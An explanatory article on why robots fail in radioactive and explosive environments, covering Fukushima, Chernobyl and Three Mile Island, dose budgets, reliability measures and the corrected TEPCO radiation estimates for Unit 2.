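# Reliability of Robots in Radioactive and Explosive Environments

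## The robots, the ways they are controlled, and what reliable means

Robots for hazardous environments work in places where radiation, gas or a blast could kill a human worker. Nuclear operators, mine rescue teams and bomb squads use them. They range from 95-gram drones to jointed booms 12 metres long. A robot that breaks down in such a place is hard to retrieve, because the hazard that kept people out is still there.

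### Four jobs

Robots are used to survey damaged reactors, including the three that melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The plant's owner, TEPCO, still has only a partial picture of their interiors. In March 2026 it flew very small drones through Unit 3's containment vessel, the sealed shell around the reactor. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) reports that high water in the vessel left only one opening available, a pipe about 140 mm wide. The drones had about 13 minutes of battery life and flew through fog in which their cameras could see about 3 metres. The footage was used to make a three-dimensional reconstruction, and in August TEPCO announced an oval hole up to 3 metres across in the bottom of the reactor's pressure vessel, as reported in Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026).

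Surveys like this come before the main task of removing the melted fuel. The three reactors hold about 880 tonnes of it, according to Xinhua. TEPCO has so far removed about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). In October, it put a robotic arm into Unit 2 to cut away obstructing rails and cables and take more pictures.

Handling waste in a glovebox is a much more confined task. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, so that a worker can handle radioactive material without touching it. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, has about 700 old gloveboxes to dispose of, some of them 60 years old, according to the BBC's *Robotic arms could aid nuclear 'glovebox' clean-up*. Some still hold contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects, which could pierce a glove and the hand inside it.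 World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* reports that engineers fitted a robotic arm into two gloveboxes on the site and operated it from a distance, with the cabinets still sealed.

After an explosion in a coal mine, rescuers most urgently need to know what is in the air. It may contain methane, which can explode again, and carbon monoxide, which can kill people before they notice it. The roof may be loose and a fire may still be burning. A robot with gas sensors and cameras can go ahead of the rescue team, often trailing a cable because radio does not carry far through rock.

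To inspect a suspected bomb, a technician remotely drives a small tracked robot up to the package and looks at it through the robot's cameras. The robot may carry an X-ray set, an arm to move or open things, or a device that fires a jet of water to break the bomb apart before it can detonate. The technician can accept losing the robot but not setting off the bomb in the wrong place.

### Two meanings of "explosive environment"

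People call both the mine and the bomb scene explosive environments, and for an engineer they have little in common.

The air in the mine can burn. *ATEX equipment and explosive atmospheres*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines an explosive atmosphere as a mixture of dangerous substances with air in which combustion spreads through the whole mixture after ignition. The substances can be gases, vapours, mists or dusts. The guidance does not cover intentional explosives, such as those used in quarries.

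In a potentially explosive atmosphere, the robot itself can cause an explosion. A spark from a motor, a hot battery or a static charge on a plastic cover may be enough. Explosion-protected equipment has been certified by an independent body not to ignite such an atmosphere. The European directive on this equipment, published on EUR-Lex (2026), exempts ordinary road and rail vehicles but not vehicles meant for potentially explosive atmospheres, so having wheels does not exempt a robot built for them.

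Certificates for explosive atmospheres cover only specific conditions. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X* describes a four-legged inspection robot for oil, gas and chemical plants that uses flameproof and pressurised enclosures and low-energy circuits to keep sparks and hot surfaces away from the surrounding gas. Its certificate covers Zone 1, where explosive gas is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation, and Zone 2, where it is unlikely and brief. It does not cover hydrogen, explosive dust, or Zone 0, where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods. It would not cover a coal mine either, because European rules put mining equipment in a separate group. A buyer therefore has to check which gas the certificate covers and how often that gas can be present.

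At a bomb scene, the danger usually comes from the device rather than the air. The device may go off if the robot knocks it, lifts it or, with some detonators, transmits radio signals too close to it. Certification for use in flammable gas does not cover these risks. Flammable vapour can also be present, as when a car bomb is leaking petrol.

### Radiation: grays, sieverts and dose rate

Radiation does damage by depositing energy in whatever it passes through. The absorbed dose is the energy deposited per kilogram of material, measured in grays (Gy). One gray is 1 joule per kilogram, or 100 rads in the older unit. The sievert (Sv) weights the absorbed dose for harm to living tissue. The weight is 1 for gamma rays, so 1 gray of gamma rays equals 1 sievert, and 20 for alpha particles. Engineers rate electronics in grays, and regulators set limits for workers in sieverts.

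Dose rate is dose per unit of time, usually per hour. At nuclear sites it ranges from a few times natural background to many sieverts an hour, according to *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (Mascarich, Wilson and colleagues, 2017). A machine has to survive the total dose, which is the rate multiplied by the hours it spends there.

The Unit 3 drones make a convenient worked example. TEPCO measured about 0.6 Gy per hour near the opening and rated each drone for 200 Gy. At that rate a drone would last about 330 hours, and a ten-minute flight uses up 0.1 Gy. A person standing in the same spot would pass 0.7 Gy in 70 minutes, and 0.7 Gy is the level at which radiation sickness begins, according to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places*, from the magazine of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. (The rate deeper inside was still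 unknown. TEPCO planned to estimate it from the speckle that radiation left on the video.)

The same article gives a much higher dose rate for JET, a British fusion machine now being dismantled, where it can reach 3,000 Gy per hour at the start of maintenance. One of the Fukushima drones would reach its limit there in four minutes. JET's engineers therefore keep the electronics in a safe area and run a cable to them from every motor and sensor. A claim that a robot is "radiation-tolerant" is useful only if it states the dose, the dose rate and the exposure time.

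### Three ways of controlling a robot

A person controls a **remotely operated** robot by cable or radio. Examples include the Sellafield glovebox arm and the Unit 3 drones, which Newsday reported pilots flew one at a time. The better systems give the operator more than a picture. For example, one of JET's manipulators passes forces back to the operator's hands, so the operator can feel a bolt tightening.

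A **programmed controller** is software in which engineers have written responses to the situations they foresaw. At Sellafield, programmed robots in sealed rooms bolt and unbolt waste containers, and engineers there can now check existing robot programmes in a simulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots*. A programmed controller can also adapt its movements through model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict the results of several possible movements and picks the best one, many times a second. This method can handle a good deal of variety, as long as the model matches the robot and the ground under it.

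A **learned controller** turns sensor readings into movements using a rule that a computer has fitted to data or practice, rather than one written by an engineer. The rule is usually stored in a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, while engineers build the simulated scenarios and choose the reward. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a University of York project that trained a robot arm this way to work in a mock-up glovebox, with 3D-printed "fuel pellets" and a makeshift glass wall to confuse the cameras.

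Real robots mix these types of control. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, walking repeat inspection routes in highly radioactive areas. In 2025 an operator controlled one from beyond the site boundary. Software places the robot's feet, as Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains. An earlier version of this software ran dozens of predictive controllers side by side, each with a different stepping plan, and scored them to choose one. The company then trained a neural network, over more than a million simulations, to handle the part of the problem that its engineers found hardest to program. A single predictive controller still does the rest. A Spot with that software can combine remote operation, programming and learning at different levels.

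Staff plan ANYmal X's inspection round, and the robot finds its own path and continues a stored mission if the network drops out. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* traces the robot's walking to reinforcement learning in a virtual world. Whether a robot "uses AI" is less useful to know than who or what chooses its goal, route and individual movements, and what happens when each of those choices is bad.

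Human operators remotely controlled most robots in the historical record. As late as 2017, Mascarich and colleagues described autonomous operation as a step beyond the state of the art in nuclear robotics. Learned control in damaged reactors is still largely at the planning stage. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 on using AI-controlled robots at Fukushima, with survey drones and pipe-cutting arms among the candidates. Because the record consists mainly of remotely operated machines, it provides little evidence for either part of the common claim that programmed devices fail in such places and that adaptive ones would be safer.

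### Reliability in numbers

Reliability is the probability that a machine does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Both the time and the conditions matter, but sales material tends to omit them.

The commonest measure is mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating hours divided by the number of failures. It is not a promise of that many trouble-free hours. If failures arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of getting through a job of *t* hours without one is

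R(t) = e^(−t / MTBF)

With an MTBF of 100 hours, a 10-hour job succeeds about 90% of the time. A 100-hour job succeeds only 37% of the time.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) also depends on what counts as a failure. Boston Dynamics tracks Spot's mean time between falls, which is sensible for a company improving a walking controller. A site manager might ignore a fall if the robot gets up again, but count a lost radio link, which the company's measure leaves out. MTBF also depends on where the robot was run, so a figure measured on clean, level floors may not hold elsewhere. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended the measure so that the failure rate varies with operating conditions, to predict whether a robot would finish a particular mission.

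Availability is the share of time that a machine is fit for use, calculated as uptime divided by uptime plus repair time. A robot that runs 100 hours between failures and takes 25 hours to repair has an availability of 80%. If the same robot works in a contaminated cell, where each repair means two weeks of retrieval and cleaning, its availability drops to about 23%, though it breaks down no more often. If nobody can retrieve it, its first failure puts it permanently out of use. Nick Sykes, who directs the British remote-handling centre RACE, told Ingenia that designers might fit twice the usual number of motors, or tie a rope to the robot so that someone can drag it out.

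For equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as an emergency stop, the right measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when called on, rather than a measure based on operating hours. A fault in idle equipment can stay hidden until the equipment is needed, so regular testing lowers this probability. For a simple device, it is roughly the rate of hidden faults multiplied by half the time between tests. If a stop circuit develops a hidden fault once in 10,000 hours on average, and staff test it every 200 hours, it will fail on about one demand in a hundred.

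### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is a robot's ability to do its job, which is different from safety, its ability to avoid doing harm. A robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe but does no work. An arm that packs every waste can on schedule but cracks the glovebox window once a year is reliable by most measures, yet dangerous. In practice, one specification has to cover both reliability and safety. Imrie and Stefanakos's requirements for their glovebox arm include completing the task reliably and keeping the glovebox intact, and a controller could easily meet only one of them.

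The link between the two is the safe state, a condition that the robot can enter and remain in without causing harm. Designers of many machines choose stopping as the safe state, but whether that is a good choice depends on where the robot is. If it stops in a wide corridor, it has failed at its job but hurt nobody. If it blocks the only way in, it also keeps out every robot that might follow, and perhaps the people who were relying on them.

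The Unit 3 survey contained both cases. If a drone had fallen onto the flooded floor of the vessel, TEPCO would have lost one of its six drones. A crawler 130 mm across carried the drones in through an opening of about 140 mm, which was the only way into the vessel. If the crawler had jammed there, it would have harmed nobody directly but could have blocked access to the reactor.

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. A drone cannot switch off in mid-air without falling. A stationary robot in flammable gas can still ignite it while its circuits are live, so reaching a safe state may also require cutting the power, which turns off the cameras. An arm that freezes while holding a suspected bomb is not in a safe state either. Poor reliability also becomes a safety problem when a person has to go in to retrieve a stranded robot.

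### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a controller was trained or tested and those in which it is used. For example, a robot that learned to walk on dry concrete might have to cross a greasy floor. Its software has not changed and no part has broken, but the movements that kept it upright on concrete may now make it fall.

Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to changes in conditions because their rule comes from the conditions they trained in. The University of Leeds' *Animal-inspired AI robot learns to navigate unfamiliar terrain* reports that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning are often good at a specific task but struggle when the environment changes. Even moving from a simulator to a real robot is such a change, and *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measures it. The researchers collected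 data from a real Spot and a simulated one, then calculated how far apart the two sets were. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one set of data into the other. They then adjusted the simulator's uncertain settings to bring the two sets closer together. This method works well when the gap can be measured beforehand, so it can't help with a floor that no one has visited.

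Radiation alone can produce a shift. Dave Megson-Smith, a robotics researcher at the University of Bristol, told Ingenia that radiation can degrade a robot's sensor data, and compared the result to an old television with a bad signal. A navigation program that worked from clean images then has to work from fuzzy ones.

Poor radio communication can also limit remotely operated robots. At Fukushima, TEPCO found communication worse inside Unit 3 than in Unit 5, which did not melt down. The company's best guess was that water inside the vessel was absorbing the signal. Pilots could not fly drones on the south-east side at all.

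## Why robots failed in damaged nuclear plants

Nearly all experience with robots in wrecked reactors comes from three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. In *The Use of Robots to Respond to Nuclear Accidents*, Yokokohji (2021) seeks lessons from the first two that could help at Fukushima. Radiation caused fewer of the well-documented robot losses than people expect.

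### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, part of the core of Unit 2 melted and contaminated water flooded the basement of the reactor building. The building was still standing, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had five years to prepare. They built a six-wheeled vehicle with cameras and radiation meters, which operators lowered into the basement on a cable in 1984 and drove by remote control. It sent back pictures and readings, and later versions cut samples out of the concrete. The university also built a larger machine for demolition work, the Workhorse, but the plant's operator never sent it in.

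Crews at Chernobyl had months to clear all the fuel and graphite that the explosion had thrown onto neighbouring roofs, which had to be done before builders could enclose the reactor. The Soviet authorities tried about 50 robots. Engineers adapted one of them, the STR-1, from a lunar exploration vehicle, and operators used it to clear rubble from the turbine hall roof. The MF-2, nicknamed "Joker", came from West Germany to do similar work. It suffered electronic breakdowns, according to Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor*.

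Yuri Semiolenko, the Soviet official in charge of decontaminating the Chernobyl plant, later spoke about the work at a robotics conference at Carnegie Mellon. Anderson's *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* reports that the Soviets tried everything from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers, and that one machine after another failed because of radiation, moisture and debris. Semiolenko also said that American robots might have spared some of the people involved, and blamed bureaucracy and the lack of an agreement between the two countries for the robots' absence.

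Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the scientific response to Chernobyl, recorded his memories on tape before his death in 1988. In Legasov Tape Translation's *Tape 4 Side B*, he says that no country had robots ready for such work. The foreign robots the Soviets bought either could not get over the obstacles in the wrecked block or stopped responding when gamma rays knocked out their electronics. There were no suitable unmanned aircraft either, so crews flew helicopters over the reactor to take measurements.

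Both men identify rubble and radiation as the two main causes of failure. Neither gives the number of machines lost or a record of what failed first, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from their accounts.

The authorities fell back on soldiers, who ran onto the roofs, shovelled graphite over the edge and ran back. Semiolenko put the dose rate from the ruin at 1,000 rads, or 10 grays, an hour. At that rate, a person would reach the 1986 emergency limit for clean-up workers, 0.25 sieverts, in 90 seconds. One of TEPCO's 2026 drones, rated for 200 grays, would last 20 hours. Electronics can therefore survive at that dose rate if engineers choose and test them for it, but the bulldozers and the Joker were brought in from other kinds of work.

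### What radiation does to a robot

The University of Manchester's *Robots for the nuclear industry* (2022) puts radiation damage first among the barriers to wider use of robots in the industry. The damage takes several forms, and an operator who can tell them apart is more likely to recover the robot.

The slow form of radiation damage to electronics comes from accumulated dose. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and a thin layer of insulating oxide separates the gate from the silicon beneath. Gamma rays knock electrons loose in that oxide. The electrons soon escape, but defects in the oxide trap the positive charges they leave behind, and the trapped charge shifts the threshold. After a large enough dose, the transistor leaks current when it should be off, or doesn't switch at all. Some of the charge drains away once the exposure ends, so a part that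 has stopped working occasionally recovers after time in an area with less radiation.

A single-event upset happens suddenly, when one energetic particle, such as a neutron, leaves enough charge in a memory cell to turn a 1 into a 0. The circuit survives and a restart usually clears the error, but the wrong bit may already have sent a motor the wrong way. In some chips, a particle can also trigger a short circuit that burns out the chip unless the power is cut. The gamma rays from caesium-137, the main source left in Fukushima's Unit 2, rarely deposit enough energy in one spot to cause either fault. Upsets matter more near a source of neutrons. In its account of preparing Spot for Fukushima, Boston Dynamics also distinguishes between jumbled data and physical damage to circuits.

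Radiation darkens the glass in camera lenses by freeing electrons. Flaws in the glass trap these electrons and then absorb visible light, so the lens turns brown and the picture dims. The effect is worse in optical fibre because light has to cross metres of glass instead of millimetres. Makers of radiation-resistant lenses add cerium to slow the browning.

Gamma rays also add noise to camera images by freeing electrons in the image sensor, which registers them as light. The operator sees white speckle that gets denser as the dose rate rises and mostly clears when the robot moves away. The speckle makes steering harder, but TEPCO has used it to roughly estimate radiation levels. Accumulated damage can also leave some pixels permanently bright, which makes estimates from an old camera too high.

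Lead's weight limits how much shielding a robot can carry. About 6.5 mm of lead halves the gamma rays from caesium-137. Wrapping a 10 cm cube of electronics in that thickness adds about 5 kg, and cutting the dose tenfold takes more than 20 kg, nearly the weight of some of the robots that went into Fukushima. Boston Dynamics decided against a lead jacket for Spot because it would have used up the weight allowance for instruments.

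### Why Japan had no robots ready in 2011

In September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. Japanese engineers then developed robots for nuclear emergencies, but those robots could not work in the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada (2012), in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*, draw mainly organisational lessons from this failure, about who holds the robots, who operates them in an emergency, and how the machines and crews fit together as one system.

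Storing a robot is not enough to prepare for an emergency, as the probability of failure on demand (Section 1) shows. Suppose a stored robot develops a hidden fault once in five years on average. If its owner tests and repairs it every year, it will fail on roughly one call-out in ten. If it sits untouched for ten years, the chance that it no longer works is 86%. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any emergency machine. It leaves out the operators, who also get out of practice.

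Tobe (2011), in *American robots in Japan highlight nuclear safety myth*, blames the authorities' overconfidence in their plants, which led them not to keep emergency robots. Tobe also reports that American companies that lent robots to TEPCO found the utility had picked senior employees for training, although people in their twenties who had grown up with video games were better operators.

*Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* (Asama, 2021), a commentary by a University of Tokyo roboticist involved in the response, reports that TEPCO could not keep track of which robots existed or what they could do. Researchers and manufacturers, in turn, did not know which jobs needed doing, or where. They set up a task force to share this information, and discussed basic questions such as how much radiation the parts could withstand and whether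 radio would work inside the buildings. The first ground robots, two American PackBots, entered the reactor buildings on 17 April, five weeks after the earthquake.

Japan has since put more effort into training robot operators. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency had 24 trained operators by April 2021, according to its *Operating Robots Entering the Accident Site on Behalf of a Person*. They practise driving the robots using only camera views. Because sessions are held only once or twice a year, each begins with a review of the last one.

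### Quince and the other robots of 2011

Quince, a Japanese rescue robot, weighed about 26 kg and could climb stairs on its tracks. Its developers had built it for chemical, radiological and explosive disasters, and they changed it considerably before it went to Fukushima. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they exposed its electrical components to gamma rays to check that they would survive, replaced a camera that had moving parts with one that had none, and simplified the controls for novice drivers. They also mounted an ordinary digital dosimeter on the robot to measure radiation and pointed a camera at its display.

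Radio could not reach the robot inside the reactor buildings, so it trailed a communications cable. On 24 June 2011 it failed in its first task, which was to sample water in a basement and install a level gauge there. It successfully surveyed the third floor of Unit 2 in July. On 20 October its cable snagged on the way back down from a completed survey of the fifth floor. The operators lost contact with it on the third floor, where it was still stranded when Nuclear Engineering International described it in August 2012.

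The radiation tests had done nothing to prevent that. Two more Quinces, each with a device that wound the cable in automatically, continued the surveys. More than a decade later, Spot's operators dealt with the same problem by having the robot set down small radio relays around the site as it went, to pass its signals along.

The performance of other machines at Fukushima varied from job to job. Asama counts more than 30 types of remote-controlled equipment there. Some of the most productive were ordinary construction machines. Over seven months in 2011, operators used unmanned diggers and dump trucks to remove about 20,000 cubic metres of rubble, much of it highly radioactive. The Warrior, a large American tracked robot, worked mechanically as a floor cleaner but hardly lowered the radiation, and operators used it to shift obstacles instead. A four-legged robot ran into trouble while inspecting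 pipes. A working group studied the fault and proposed a modification, and a later survey succeeded.

Asama also records a clear success for programmed control. In June 2013 the construction company Kajima announced that it had fully automated the removal of highly radioactive debris from Unit 3. Unmanned dump trucks carried the debris about 1 km to a storage facility, and unmanned forklifts ran an 800-metre round trip that included a slope and a three-point turn. Software written in advance suited this work because the route was fixed and the load was much the same each time, conditions seldom found inside a reactor.

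### Unit 2, February 2017

The best-documented failures happened within a week of each other, on the same rail in Unit 2's containment vessel. The rail runs from a pipe through the vessel's wall to the pedestal, the concrete cylinder that supports the reactor vessel. Workers used to move the machinery that drives the control rods on it. TEPCO wanted to send a robot along the rail to look for melted fuel inside the pedestal.

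In January 2017 staff first pushed a camera into the Unit 2 containment vessel and found deposits on the rail. TEPCO's *2号機原子炉格納容器内部調査について* (2017) describes black paste mixed with flakes and pebble-like lumps, soft on top and stuck fast underneath. TEPCO sent in a cleaning robot ahead of the survey robot to blast the deposits away with water. TEPCO's *２号機 原子炉格納容器内部調査における堆積物除去作業の実施状況について* (2017) reports that on 7 February the robot was working but the water pump would not start. Staff replaced the pump and began cleaning two days later.

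After about two hours, the cleaning robot had cleared a fifth of the planned stretch. It had also driven up onto the deposits, and its camera view had gone dark, according to TEPCO (2017). Both cameras became noisy before they darkened, and the deposits grew thicker as the robot went further in (Yamaguchi, 2017, *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation*). The operators called off the work seven hours early. According to the press report *Radiation level in Fukushima No. 2 reactor measured higher*, the robot might have stayed in the vessel if they had lost the picture completely.

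Retrieving the robot kept the passage clear for the next one, but it exposed workers to radiation. They sealed the robot in an acrylic pipe, and the dose rate at the pipe's surface was 120 millisieverts an hour. Workers received an average dose of 0.28 millisieverts that day, and the highest dose was 1.66, below the planned limit of 3.

The surveyor, a small tracked robot called Scorpion, went in on 16 February over a rail that was still mostly dirty. It got further than the cleaning robot had, but its left track jammed about three metres short of the pedestal, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. The Guardian's *Dying robots and failing hope* puts the jam two hours into a planned ten-hour mission. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) records that staff cut the cable and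 left the robot beside the rail, where it would not block later machines. TEPCO got temperature and radiation readings and pictures of the structures nearby, but Scorpion did not inspect the inside of the pedestal.

The cleaning robot's failure probably contributed to Scorpion's. Some of the deposit had stuck fast to the rail, so no one can be sure that cleaning would have let Scorpion through, but the planners had thought it worth doing for that purpose.

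### The dose budget

TEPCO blamed radiation for the dark cameras on the cleaning robot, and at the time the arithmetic seemed to support it. The calculation is a budget. A robot should leave before its total dose reaches what its weakest necessary part can stand, with something in hand:

working time = tolerated dose ÷ (dose rate × safety margin)

The safety margin is needed because parts from different batches fail at different doses, and the dose rate ahead of the robot is often a guess. With a margin of 2, a robot that can withstand 1,000 grays should be withdrawn after absorbing 500.

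TEPCO had designed the robot and its cameras to withstand 100 sieverts an hour for 10 hours, or a total of 1,000 grays of gamma radiation. It estimated from speckle in the front camera's images that the dose rate during the cleaning was 650 grays an hour, give or take 30%. At that rate, the robot would reach its limit in about an hour and a half. The cameras darkened after about two hours, and TEPCO told the press that the timing was consistent with the dose.

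TEPCO withdrew the figure five months later. It had rechecked its method because the readings were far higher than the 20 to 40 grays an hour measured in an August 2013 survey. TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) identifies two errors in the estimate from the cameras.

The radiation estimate was too high partly because of a wrong software setting. The software counted a pixel as radiation noise if it was brighter than a threshold, and engineers had calibrated it with the threshold at 70. Staff lowered the threshold to 50 to check the equipment in a low-radiation area and didn't reset it, so the software counted many pixels that it should have ignored. Restoring the threshold reduced the estimate from 650 to 180 grays an hour.

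The other error was that engineers had calibrated the camera with cobalt-60, while most of the gamma rays in the vessel came from caesium-137. Tests showed that caesium produces more speckle for the same dose. Correcting both errors lowered the estimate to 80 grays an hour. The table multiplies each estimate by the robot's two hours of work, with ranges calculated from TEPCO's.

| Basis | Dose rate (Gy/h) | Dose in 2 hours (Gy) | Time to reach 1,000 Gy |
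|---|---|---|---|
| Design assumption | 100 | 200 | 10 hours |
| First estimate | 650 (450–850) | 1,300 (900–1,700) | 1.5 hours (1.2–2.2) |
| Threshold corrected | 180 (130–240) | 360 (260–480) | 5.6 hours (4.2–7.7) |
| Threshold and source corrected | 80 (50–100) | 160 (100–200) | 12.5 hours (10–20) |

Based on the corrected figure, the cameras failed after absorbing at most about 160 grays, or 16% of the dose TEPCO had designed them to withstand. The true dose was probably lower, because the robot did not spend all its time where radiation was highest. Reaching the design limit therefore no longer explains the failure.

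The first diagnosis was also partly circular, because the high dose rate used to explain the camera's failure had been estimated from the noisy picture the camera produced as it failed.

TEPCO did not give a new cause for the darkening when it corrected its figure. Radiation could still be responsible if the cameras were less resistant than their rating, or if they came very close to a highly radioactive lump in the deposits. Water from the cleaning jets, dirt on the lenses or a fault in the lights, power supply or cable could also explain it. Because these causes need different remedies, an engineer using the corrected figure would first irradiate an identical camera, with its cable and power supply attached, to test its rating, and would check the seals. The original figure would have led the engineer to order cameras that could withstand several times the dose.

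At the corrected rate of 80 grays an hour, the robot would have received about 720 grays over the roughly nine hours of work originally planned. That is below its 1,000-gray rating but well above the 500 grays that a safety margin of 2 would allow.

Scorpion's reading also needed correcting, even though it came from dosimeters rather than a camera. In a March 2017 report published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the Japanese government warned that the camera estimates might carry a large error and gave Scorpion's 210 sieverts an hour as the actual measurement. To save time, TEPCO had calculated that figure from only two of the robot's four dosimeters, one of which consistently read higher than the rest. The average of all four was 70 grays an hour. Noise in Scorpion's own camera had suggested only 5 to 13 on the day, an early sign that 210 was too high. The error does not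 affect the explanation of why Scorpion stopped. According to Yamaguchi, it had the same 1,000-gray design limit, and two hours at even the higher rate would have exposed it to only 420 grays.

The same arithmetic can be used to check suppliers' claims. Boston Dynamics reports that testers exposed its Spot robot to 82 times the annual dose allowed for humans, and later to three times that, without causing a failure. If the allowed dose is the American limit for workers, 50 millisieverts a year, the larger test comes to about 12 grays. Spot may well tolerate far more, since nobody has found its limit, and the company reports no radiation trouble at Fukushima, where the robot has worked since 2022. But the test showed only that Spot can survive about 12 grays, and a robot beside the rail in Unit 2, where the dose rate is 80 grays an hour, would receive that in nine minutes.

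Many other jobs expose robots to much less radiation. On the fifth floor of Unit 2, TEPCO is removing used fuel from a storage pool. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) puts the dose rate there at 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, which is too high for people to stay long. At that rate, electronics rated for 200 grays would last more than four years. TEPCO operates the crane by remote control, and by mid-August it had removed all 28 unused fuel assemblies and the first 7 of 587 used ones, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). In such places, a snagged cable or blocked track is much more likely to stop a robot than radiation is.

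### Robots built for one job

Hiroshi Endo, an engineer who worked on a robot arm for the International Space Station before designing one for Fukushima, found the space project easier. He told the Los Angeles Times that conditions in orbit are known and do not change, whereas nobody knew what was inside the reactors (*At Japan's Fukushima nuclear complex, robots aiding the cleanup after 2011 disaster*, 2016). *Development and Application of Robotics for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Okuzumi, Matsuzaki and Okada, 2024) describes how engineers at Fukushima responded by building different robots for the conditions in each unit. Several of these robots worked well.

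Unit 3's containment vessel held deep water, so in July 2017 operators steered a small swimming robot into it. Over four days they obtained the first images from inside the reactor's pedestal, which showed damaged structures and what looked like solidified melted material, according to the IAEA's *Events and highlights on the progress related to Fukushima Daiichi*. A swimming robot has no tracks that can jam on rubble, but operators still have to manage its cable.

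TEPCO returned to Unit 2 in February 2019 with a probe carrying a camera, lights and a pair of mechanical fingers. The company had previously examined what the deposits looked like and now wanted to know whether a gripper could pick them up. Operators lowered the probe from above, so nothing had to drive along the dirty rail this time. They touched the deposits at six places, and TEPCO concluded that some of the debris could be lifted, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

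For Unit 1, engineers divided the work among six types of swimming robot. The first fitted guide rings to control the others' cables, and the rest had tasks such as close inspection, measuring the thickness of the deposits and taking samples. In May 2022, one of the robots photographed bare reinforcing bars at the opening of the pedestal, which holds up the reactor vessel. The concrete that should have covered the bars was gone. Engineers confirmed that they were reinforcing bars by comparing the pictures with photographs from the plant's construction, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2022).

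The sampling robot in that set stopped partway through its work on 12 January 2023. Staff could not reproduce the fault on 31 January, so they attributed it to a foreign object that had temporarily jammed the mechanism, according to *1号機 PCV内部調査（後半）について* (2023) by TEPCO and IRID, the research institute that developed many of the robots. The robot finished its first round of sampling the next day. The explanation may be right, but because staff could not reproduce the fault, they have not fixed it.

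### Less than a gram of fuel

In early 2017 TEPCO still planned to start extracting melted fuel in 2021. It planned to use a long robotic arm, which would enter Unit 2 through the same pipe that the cleaning robot and Scorpion had used. The arm was still being tested in August 2022. IRID and TEPCO's *2号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の準備状況* (2022) reports that the arm looked able to cut through the rail and cables at the mouth of the pipe with a jet of water and abrasive, but lists points that needed improvement. TEPCO took its first samples with a simpler device, a telescopic pole with a gripper on the end.

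That was due to start in August 2024. Just beforehand, staff found they had put the pipes that push the device forward in the wrong order, according to the Japan Times. They corrected the order and began in September. On 17 September the control room stopped receiving pictures from two of the device's four cameras. Both were at the tip, and without them the operators could not see what the gripper was doing. They had been about to pick up a fragment of less than 3 grams, Newsday reported.

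Staff pulled the device back into its sealed enclosure outside the vessel and found no visible damage to the cameras, according to TEPCO's *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024). They also checked the cables, connections and video converters. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) lists insufficient voltage caused by high radiation as one probable cause of the failure. If that was the cause, the cameras might recover in the enclosure, where radiation was lower. Staff switched them on and off there and tried a higher voltage on 4 October, but neither worked. TEPCO's explanation is plausible because trapped charge disturbs transistors, but the failed recovery attempts did not confirm it.

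Workers had to replace the cameras by hand, reaching into the enclosure through a side hatch. They wore cotton gloves under three layers of rubber ones, and added leather gloves to connect cables. Crews had first rehearsed on a full-size model to test whether they could do such delicate work in that clothing. They had fitted both cameras by 18 October, which restored the video. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reports that TEPCO resumed the retrieval at the end of the month. In November, TEPCO brought out 0.7 grams of debris.

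A second attempt in 2025, with an improved gripper, brought the total collected to about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the melted fuel in the three reactors. The samples are for laboratory analysis, so their small size does not mean the work failed. But collecting them took two rounds of work, a reassembly and a camera replacement, with people steering the robot at every step.

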